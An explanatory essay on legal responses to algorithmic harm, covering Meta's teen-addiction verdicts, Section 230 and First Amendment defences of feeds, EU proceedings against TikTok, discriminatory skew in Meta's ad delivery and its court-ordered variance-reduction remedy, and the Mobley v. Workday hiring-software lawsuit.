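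He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund that will be spent over five years, mostly on treatment. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must also stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It must not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the child.

Biedscheid refused to order changes to the design of the algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert on them, had said that Meta could use the same data to optimize for other goals and could ask users more often what they value. Biedscheid found the state's requests too vague to enforce and thought they would probably conflict with federal law. He also did not order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because Meta's competitors were not parties to the case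 and would have been free to keep those features.

Meta therefore has to pay for some effects of its objective but may keep the objective. The ban on recommending children to strangers removes the worst results without changing what the software optimizes for. A fixed payment also gives Meta little reason to change how it values another hour of a teenager's time, unless it expects more lawsuits. Biedscheid's criticism of the state was reasonable, though. A court that tells a company to give more weight to wellbeing has to say how much more and how to measure it, which is a much harder form of the problem of choosing *w* for the feed.

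### Section 230 and the line between design and content

The federal law that worried Biedscheid is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta.

Lawyers in both cases tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the platforms instead of the posts. In Los Angeles, Kuhl instructed jurors to apply this distinction. AEI, a think tank that criticized the verdict, quotes the instruction that a company was not liable for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Jurors could hold it liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of the platform's own design or operation.

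Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

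A feature can cause harm even if it only works in combination with content. Meta is right that endless scroll would not hook anyone without appealing content, but if two teenagers have access to the same videos and only the one with autoplay and midnight notifications loses sleep, those features made the difference. The distinction between features and content works fairly well for notifications and like counts, which a company can remove without changing what anyone posts, but it works badly for ranking, which only chooses among posts.

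Kuhl's instruction therefore excluded the part of the system that learns by itself. People invented, tested and decided to keep infinite scroll and autoplay, so *K.G.M.* does not settle who is responsible for a harmful pattern that a recommender learns. Kuhl allowed liability for infinite scroll and autoplay as design, whereas Biedscheid thought an order to change them might violate Section 230 because they affect how users see posts.

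Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge in Nylah's feed. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, revived most of it. The judges reasoned that the algorithm's selection was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's expression. They stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video.

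In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and neighbouring states, reached the opposite result. In 2015, a white supremacist murdered M.P.'s father and eight other people at a church in Charleston. M.P. alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the killer by showing him extremist posts because such posts hold attention. The court upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit. It held that deciding how to arrange and display other people's material is part of a publisher's work, whether an editor or an algorithm does it. It also held that she had not plausibly alleged that Facebook's conduct was a direct enough cause of her father's murder.

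*M.P.* is probably closer to what Congress wrote. Newspapers have always put the stories most likely to sell on the front page, and a website that lost its protection by arranging posts would have little protection left. *Anderson* is more attractive as policy, because only TikTok decided to show Nylah the video. Kuhl's instruction on recommendations takes the same approach as *M.P.*, so a California appeal court could agree with the Fourth Circuit and still uphold K.G.M.'s award. An expert interviewed by American University (2026) suggested that Section 230 may matter less for chatbots, which generate their own output.

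### Whether a feed that nobody edits is speech

The companies' other defence is the First Amendment, which limits the power of American courts and legislatures to penalize speech. In the leading case on feeds, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade associations for technology companies challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does.

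In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI tool.

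These doubts create a problem for any company whose ranker has learned to favour upsetting videos. To rebut a claim of malice, the company will want to prove that no employee chose the videos and that the software followed what users watched. But stronger proof of this makes the feed look less like the company's own message. If the company instead claims that the feed expresses its editorial judgment, a plaintiff can cite *Anderson* to argue that Section 230 does not cover the company's own expression.

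The company could answer that choosing the objective is itself an editorial decision, and that an editor who prints whatever sells is still an editor. This is a reasonable argument, although an editor has usually read the stories before printing them. Kagan's exception also covers only feeds that respond "solely" to users' behaviour, and Meta's does not, because Meta removes posts that break its rules before ranking the rest largely by predicted engagement. Within the same feed, removing a post for hatred might be protected speech, while ranking a dieting video first for a girl who lingered on the last one might not be fully protected.

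Kuhl rejected the First Amendment defence in *K.G.M.*, as she did the Section 230 defence, because the harm came from the design regardless of what the posts expressed. Both companies are likely to raise the First Amendment defence again on appeal.

### When an indifferent algorithm was a good defence

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), Twitter, Facebook and Google had a stronger defense because their algorithms treated all kinds of content the same way. A gunman from the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued the three companies. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the recommendation algorithms had brought its posts to more people.

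The relatives sued under an anti-terrorism law that holds liable anyone who aids a terrorist act by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court unanimously held that their allegations, even if true, were not enough. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any post with any user likely to look at it. The companies had treated ISIS like everyone else, and the relatives had not connected the platforms with this attack. In a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the court declined to rule on Section 230.

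*Taamneh* and *K.G.M.* came out differently mainly because the claims required different states of mind. Aiding a crime requires knowing participation, and an algorithm that ranks ISIS and cookery videos by the same formula is poor evidence of that. Negligence requires only overlooking a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Under that standard, the company may be at fault for not correcting a formula that takes no account of harm.

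General knowledge of misuse was also not enough to establish liability in *Taamneh*, but statistics about teenagers as a group were important evidence against Meta in New Mexico. Meta's figures on groomers are stronger evidence than anything the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* alleged about ISIS, because they measured what the recommender did for a known kind of offender. But a parent who accused Meta of knowingly assisting one particular abuser would probably need more evidence than a percentage.

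### The European Union's proceedings

European regulators can act against a platform's design without an injured plaintiff. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for serious risks from their design, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before they introduce important new functions. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. The SEC's withdrawn rule would have placed a similar duty on investment firms. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, opened proceedings covering addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024.

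On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations breach the Act. It thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. Preliminary findings are not a decision, and TikTok had the right to inspect the evidence and reply.

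The Commission's suggestions cover the recommender, which Kuhl kept from the jury and Biedscheid declined to alter. The Commission can find a breach of the Act without proving that a platform meant to addict anyone. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if the company broke the Act "intentionally or negligently".

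## Meta's ad delivery and discrimination that no advertiser asked for

Meta also uses software to decide who sees each advertisement on Facebook. An employer can ask Meta to show a job to every adult in a state, and Meta may then show it mostly to men, although neither company wanted that. American law offers two main ways to challenge such a result. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Meta has faced both kinds of claim over its advertising system.

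### How an ad drifts away from its audience

The advertiser supplies the text, picture and budget, and picks an audience. This stage is called targeting. Meta alone controls the next stage, delivery, because there are never enough spaces to show every ad to everyone eligible. Each time a space opens on somebody's screen, Meta runs an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for what an ad is worth in that auction:

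total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bids too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a sawmill bids $1 per click to advertise a job to all adults. The numbers below are invented and leave out the quality score.

| Cause of the skew | Viewer | Predicted click rate | Value of the job ad | Best rival ad | Does the job ad appear? |
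|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned relevance | Man | 2.0% | 2.0¢ | 1.8¢ | Yes |
| Learned relevance | Woman | 1.5% | 1.5¢ | 1.8¢ | No |
| Price | Man | 2.0% | 2.0¢ | 1.8¢ | Yes |
| Price | Woman | 2.1% | 2.1¢ | 2.2¢ | No |

In the top half of the table, Meta predicts that women are slightly less interested than men. Because only one ad can win each space, a gap of half a percentage point is enough that no women see the ad. In the bottom half, women are more likely than men to click, but other advertisers will pay more to reach them. Real auctions vary from moment to moment, so the audience is usually skewed toward men rather than all male.

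### Price and learned relevance

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad in 191 countries for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and set it to reach both men and women. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women, even though women who saw it were more likely to click. They attribute the gap to price, because younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm that buys the cheapest views will buy more views by men.

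Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested that explanation and then looked for a separate effect of the ad's content. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. When they ran the same ad to the same audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of viewers who were men fell from over 55% on the lowest budgets to under 45% on the highest. An advertiser can therefore reach a smaller share of women just because its budget is low.

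The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. More than 75% of the people shown a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those shown a cosmetics ad were women. The picture had the largest effect on who saw the ad. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within about an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

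That suggested Facebook was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To test this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. When they aimed these ads at all American adults, the invisible "male" pictures reached an audience of about 60% men and the invisible "female" pictures about 45% men. No viewer could have reacted to the difference, so it almost certainly came from Facebook's predictions.

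They also advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records so that a person's location indicated their race. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Among housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%.

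Both explanations can be true of the same ad. In the price explanation, the skew starts with what other advertisers will pay and Meta's auction passes it on, while in the relevance explanation it starts with Meta's prediction about a group. Ali and colleagues warn that their results describe only the ads they ran, not all job ads for lumberjacks. But they ran their job ads at the same time, with the same budget and targeting the same people, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain why the lumber and cashier ads reached such different audiences.

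Facebook had told reporters that federal housing officials had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. After this study, it was much harder for the company to say it didn't know of the risk.

### The test that began at a power station

The disparate impact test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). At its power station in Draper, North Carolina, Duke Power had confined Black employees to the labour department, which paid the least. On the day in 1965 when the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better-paid departments to pass two general aptitude tests, in addition to the high school diploma it already required. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who had joined before these requirements did their jobs well without meeting them.

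The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation", and that good intent does not excuse a requirement unrelated to the job.

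*Griggs* supplied the first two steps of the modern test. The Supreme Court added another in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), and Congress wrote all three into the employment statute in 1991:

1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and proves that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is justified, for example because it measures ability to do the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the defendant's purpose with less disparity.

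In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the federal Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas charity alleged that the state had given too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black inner-city areas and too few to White suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy stressed that a statistical imbalance is not enough to prove such a claim. He described a "robust causality requirement", meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. A year later, the trial judge ruled against the charity because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the imbalance.

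### Applying the test to an ad auction

At step one, a plaintiff can identify the delivery algorithm as the practice and use paired ads to prove that it causes the disparity. This is better evidence of causation than most discrimination plaintiffs have, because an experimenter can hold everything but the ad constant. A skew that comes from price is harder to attribute to Meta. Meta could say that rival advertisers made women more expensive to reach and that Kennedy's causality requirement exists for this situation. A plaintiff could reply that Meta designed the auction and chose to sell job ads through it. That reply seems reasonable, since Duke Power was liable even though it had not created North Carolina's unequal schools, but a court that took Kennedy's warning seriously might reject it.

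At step two, Meta would argue that relevant ads benefit everybody, because people see things they care about and advertisers waste less money. This argument is persuasive for music. In the 2019 experiments, an ad for the best country albums reached an audience that was 80% White, while an ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% White, and it is hard to see who was wronged. The argument is less persuasive for jobs, where a click is only a proxy for what the employer wants. A civil rights group's complaint in *ERC v. Meta* cites an internship ad by the Muslim Public Affairs Council that went to an audience that was 73% male, although far more women than men apply for the programme. If that is right, Meta's prediction was bad for the advertiser as well as for women.

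Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, makes a more basic objection to the relevance defence. He quotes *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that a railway could not justify offering Black passengers fewer dining-car seats on the ground that fewer of them asked to eat. The Court said it was no answer to a passenger refused service "that, on the average, persons like him are served". Brody formerly led the legal team that built a case against Meta, and *Henderson* concerned open segregation under a railway statute. His point still exposes a weakness in predictions about groups, which can be accurate on average but wrong about an individual, such as a woman who wants a sawmill job.

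### Why the third step is a search for a better objective

The less discriminatory alternative to an optimizer's objective is a different objective, or the same one with a limit on it, much as the alternative to an ordinary employment test might be a different test.

In the relevance case in the table, 1,000 views by men produce 20 clicks. If Meta instead maximized clicks while giving women at least 40% of the views, 600 views by men would produce 12 clicks and 400 by women would produce 6, for a total of 18. The employer would lose a tenth of its clicks and reach 400 women it would otherwise have missed. Someone would also have to pay for higher bids, because Meta would need to bid more than $1.20 per click to win the women's views. At their 1.5% click rate, $1.20 per click comes to 1.8 cents per view, which only matches the rival's bid.

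A court at step three would have to decide whether 18 clicks serve the employer's purpose as well as 20 do, or nearly as well. The judge would be reviewing the same kind of choice as the choice of *w* for the feed. The answer also depends on how one describes the purpose. The limit means fewer clicks for an employer that wants clicks, but it might not hurt one that wants good applicants. Similarly, changing the hospital algorithm's target from cost to illness made the algorithm better at finding sick patients.

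Ali and colleagues suggest alternatives such as turning off optimization for some ads and showing them to a random sample of the audience, moving jobs and housing to a separate listings service, or building a fairness limit into the algorithm. Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which researchers placed job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found a gender skew only on Facebook, which is some evidence that a business can operate with less skew.

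This kind of limit creates a legal difficulty because Meta has to estimate people's race or sex to apply it. Kennedy wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that courts should favour race-neutral remedies and that racial targets or quotas might raise constitutional questions. A company that corrects a disparity too directly could therefore face a disparate treatment claim from people the correction disadvantages.

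### The federal settlement

In June 2022, the federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department called it its first case against algorithmic discrimination under that law. The government alleged that Meta engaged in disparate treatment by designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and that the algorithms' results had a disparate impact. Government researchers had tested housing ads for two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% White. They alleged that Meta steered ads for each town towards users of its majority race, even among people with similar incomes, ages and locations.

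The Justice Department (2022) filed its complaint together with a settlement in which Meta denied any wrongdoing, so no court ruled on either claim. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That amount is trivial for Meta, and the company's promise to change its software mattered much more. Meta built a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads, and the settlement's term ran to June 2026.

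Variance here means the difference in makeup between the people eligible to see an ad and those who see it. The system compares each group's share of the ad's *impressions* (the number of times it appears) with the group's share of all ad impressions among the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of these gaps. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. When the variance grows, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids to reduce it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex, which may help with Kennedy's concern.

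The settlement required 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions to have a variance by gender of 10% or less, and 81.0% to have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less.

### What the system achieved

Imana and colleagues ran the first fully independent test of the system. They placed 36 pairs of ads, each with a one-day budget of $20, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, including golf, a hair product and university courses.

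The system did reduce variance. Without it, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender had been much less of a problem, with 15 of 18 ads below 5% even without the system.

But with the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. Meta had passed the cost of fairness on to advertisers. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, an effect called levelling down. The same effect in housing ads would hardly help people looking for a home.

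The researchers also found gaps in the settlement's targets by looking for ways an optimizer could exploit them. Variance counts impressions, not people, so an algorithm could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and still record zero variance. The targets count ads regardless of size, so Meta could meet them on small ads and ignore the biggest ones. Using data on political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. They did not find that Meta had done this, but a company can game a numerical remedy as it can any other numerical objective.

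Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where no legal targets applied. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label. With the system off, its audience was 60–65% Black. The share was 43–44% under the housing label and 55–60% under the job and credit labels. The evidence is limited to one ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where the law did not require it.

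They then tried a simpler approach, splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The researchers do not offer it as a complete solution, because few advertisers know the race of their audience and equal budgets don't guarantee equal views. But for the third step of the test, it is strong evidence that much of the cost came from how Meta implemented the remedy and not from fairness itself.

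### Claims of intent in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. Some advertisers had excluded older people or women, and she said that Facebook's own delivery algorithm also relied heavily on age and sex. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which generally requires intentional discrimination. The California Supreme Court had held in *Koebke v. Bernardo Heights Country Club* (2005) that the unequal effect of a neutral policy is not enough by itself to establish a violation of the Act.

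A trial judge dismissed the case, but a California appeal court revived it in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). The court answered *Koebke* by holding that Facebook tools such as Lookalike Audience, which finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, "are not facially neutral" (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*). If a company builds software that uses a person's sex to decide what to offer them, it has treated people differently by sex, even if it only wanted clicks.

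The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). A battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect their future children. The court held that a policy that sorts people by sex is disparate treatment even without malice. In *Feeney*, by contrast, Massachusetts had sorted people by military service, so the plaintiff had to prove the legislature's intent.

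In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, Goldman (2023) called the conclusion in *Liapes* "shocking". He objected that the court had ignored the difference between publishing ads and selling goods, and noted that insurers routinely set life insurance prices by age and sex. ICLE (2023), a law and economics research group, argued that the Unruh Act forbids only arbitrary or unreasonable distinctions and allows those that serve a legitimate business interest. Insurance is a good example for the critics because age does affect the product. But their arguments mostly address whether Facebook's reasons were good enough, and do less to show that the software was neutral. The ruling only allowed Liapes to go on with her case, so a court can still weigh those reasons later with evidence.

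Another California appeals court declined to hold an advertiser liable. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (2025), a Facebook user sued a university whose ads he had not received. According to *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted (?) Ads* (Goldman, 2025), the court noted the user's own allegation that Facebook used its algorithm whatever audience an advertiser chose. By that account, the university had not helped Facebook limit who saw its ads. If later courts agree, an advertiser that targets everyone will usually avoid liability, and a person harmed by delivery alone will have to sue the platform.

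### How intent survived in Washington

Meta's system for housing ads never covered education ads. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta in D.C. Superior Court. It alleged that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards White users. For-profit colleges often charge more, and their students are less likely to graduate.

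The group relied on a 2024 study that paired ads for for-profit and public colleges and targeted them at the same people at the same time. With neutral pictures, the audience for one for-profit college was 54.00% Black, compared with 46.61% for the matching public college. With pictures from the colleges' real ads, the gap in one pair was wider, at 54.56% to 42.35%. In all six pairs that used real ad pictures, the for-profit college's audience had a larger Black share, and the difference was statistically significant.

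Equal Rights Center bases two claims on the same facts. The disparate treatment claim is that Meta chooses who sees these ads partly by race or by "proxies" for race, and the disparate impact claim is that the algorithm is a neutral practice with unequal results. The District's Human Rights Act allows both claims, and local law matters more now that federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact.

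On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let every claim proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She called the allegation of unequal service "archetypal" and found a sufficient causal link between the algorithm and the disparity. She also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the alleged harm came from steering the ads, not from what the colleges wrote in them. She therefore did not follow the sort of reasoning that protected Facebook in *M.P. v. Meta*.

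Brody reads the order as upholding both theories, and both did survive, but Williams wrote very little about intent. Meta had argued that the group failed to allege either intentional discrimination or an unjustified impact. Her answer dealt only with impact and its cause, and did not consider whether Meta could justify the disparity. She summarized the complaint as saying that Meta "knowingly employs" its algorithm, which alleges that Meta knew it was using the algorithm, not that it knew what the algorithm did. The order is therefore a weak precedent for the idea that software can discriminate intentionally.

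There are still sound reasons why such a claim can survive at this stage, even if nobody at Meta chose the outcome. A judge must assume that the facts alleged are true, and outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm to learn what it uses. The intent a plaintiff needs also depends on how the software works:

- If Meta's engineers gave the model each user's race, the case is like *Johnson Controls*, and Meta's motive hardly matters.
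- If they gave it a substitute that they knew stood for race, a court could treat this as using race under another name. The complaint notes that Meta once sold advertisers a category called "African American (US)", and that its tracking code on a college admissions test's website recorded students' answers about ethnicity.
- If the model worked out by itself that certain friends, groups and neighbourhoods predict clicks on for-profit colleges, no person used race at all. Meta's reports and the published studies may prove that it knew of the pattern, but under *Feeney* keeping an algorithm "in spite of" a known effect is not intent. Disparate impact fits this case much better.

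Both sides can use Meta's statements. In a January 2023 report, Meta wrote that its models for housing, job and credit ads do not use protected characteristics that users report about themselves. Equal Rights Center points out that Meta has made no such promise about education ads. Meta also acknowledged in the report that personalization systems could lead to unfair outcomes by misjudging what a group is interested in, which is evidence that it knew of a general risk.

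The group also claims that Meta misled users by promising each of them the ads most relevant to them. Williams noted that the relevant parts of the District's consumer law do not require a misleading statement to be intentional. The law applied in *Trivago* did not require this either. Meta had until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

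### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European equality bodies have reached firmer conclusions about Facebook's job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users, and that Meta should have monitored and corrected its algorithm. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, found the same kind of discrimination in France and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Both acted on complaints supported by Global Witness, a campaign group that had bought job ads, targeted them neutrally and recorded who saw them.

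Both bodies treated this as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, so neither had to find that Meta wanted to keep women out of any job. Their findings are not legally binding, and Meta disagreed with the French one. But both findings address the merits, which no American court has done in the cases against Meta described here.

The UK Supreme Court had earlier decided how much a claimant must explain about the cause of a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass before applying for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody could work out why. The Home Office argued that each claimant had to prove why the group was disadvantaged and show that the same reason had affected them.

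Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous court, disagreed. Claimants have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they suffered that disadvantage themselves, but they don't have to show why the test had that effect. The employer can reply that the test is justified, or that a particular person failed for another reason, such as not preparing. She added that a sensible employer monitors the effects of its policies and looks for ways to reduce a disparity while getting the result it wants, which is close to the American third step.

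*Essop* suits machine learning because a company's own engineers may be unable to explain why a model favours one group. Under its reasoning, a woman who was not shown the sawmill's ad would not have to prove whether Meta's predictions or other advertisers' bids were the cause. *Inclusive Communities* also requires a link between a policy and a disparity, but not a full explanation of that link. In practice, though, Meta could use Kennedy's concern about disparities the defendant "did not create" to make an argument about price, whereas Hale's approach would probably leave that argument for the justification stage.

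Her other requirement is harder to meet. The civil servants knew they had failed a test, but a woman rarely learns that Facebook decided not to show her a job ad. This is partly why so much of the evidence has come from researchers and campaign groups that bought their own ads.

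## Workday's hiring software and the responsibility of the vendor

Meta runs the auction that decides who sees a job ad, so a person who objects to the result knows whose software to blame. Hiring is divided among more parties. An employer posts a job, a software company's program scores the applicants, and a recruiter may never open the low-scoring applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in California in February 2023, a rejected applicant sued Workday but none of the employers. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

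### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and gotten none. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts some of his examples. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

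Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over forty or disabled. He argues that the tools learned from biased data, and that personality tests on the platform screen out people with depression. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this claim.

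A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they sound. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application were independent and had those odds, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. With so many applicants, this would happen to many people by chance, and more often to those who apply for competitive jobs. The speed of the Unum rejection suggests that a machine made the decision, but not that it did so because of race or age.

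At an early stage, though, a plaintiff only has to make a claim plausible. Judge Rita Lin compared Mobley's experience to that of a hundred qualified applicants like him, all rejected by a single employer. She thought this, together with his allegations about the training data, was enough for the disparate impact claims to go ahead.

### What the software does

Workday's best-documented hiring tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Its objective is therefore a close match between the listed skills, which is a proxy for the applicant's ability to do the job. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose Spotlight tool also rates applications and whose Fetch tool suggests past applicants for new openings.

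Mobley also alleges that the Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told the court that the Connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes Workday as saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would answer a claim that its engineers gave the software each applicant's race, but not a claim of disparate impact, since the hospital algorithm had a disparate impact without using race. Qualifications can also indicate protected traits. For example, a résumé that lists a 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, suggests the applicant's race, sex and approximate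 age.

### Why a vendor can count as an employer

The federal statutes on job discrimination bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. The court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday might be an employment agency, but let him try again, according to Law and the Workplace (2024).

In July 2024, Lin rejected the employment agency theory for good. An employment agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself. Workday's software was involved only after he had decided to apply.

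Judge Lin accepted a different theory, that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal statutes on race, age and disability each define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have read this to cover an outside company that takes over a task employers traditionally do themselves. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance* (1982), for example, an appeals court in New York held a benefits administrator liable because it used mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin reasoned that the administrator should not have been able to avoid liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations. Employers traditionally reject applicants and choose whom to interview themselves, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed these tasks to its software.

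Under this reasoning, most software vendors are still not liable as agents of the employer. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the employer supplied the rule. Workday's tools allegedly supply part of the rule. This is a sensible distinction, but it will be hard to apply to a tool that employers can adjust.

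Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that it knows rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

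Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin held that Workday had raised the point too late and was wrong anyway. She reasoned that *Miller* was meant to protect people with limited resources whom an employer already controls, while Workday is a large company whose customers are not alleged to control its algorithms. The Ninth Circuit has not decided the question, so Lin's theory could still fail on appeal.

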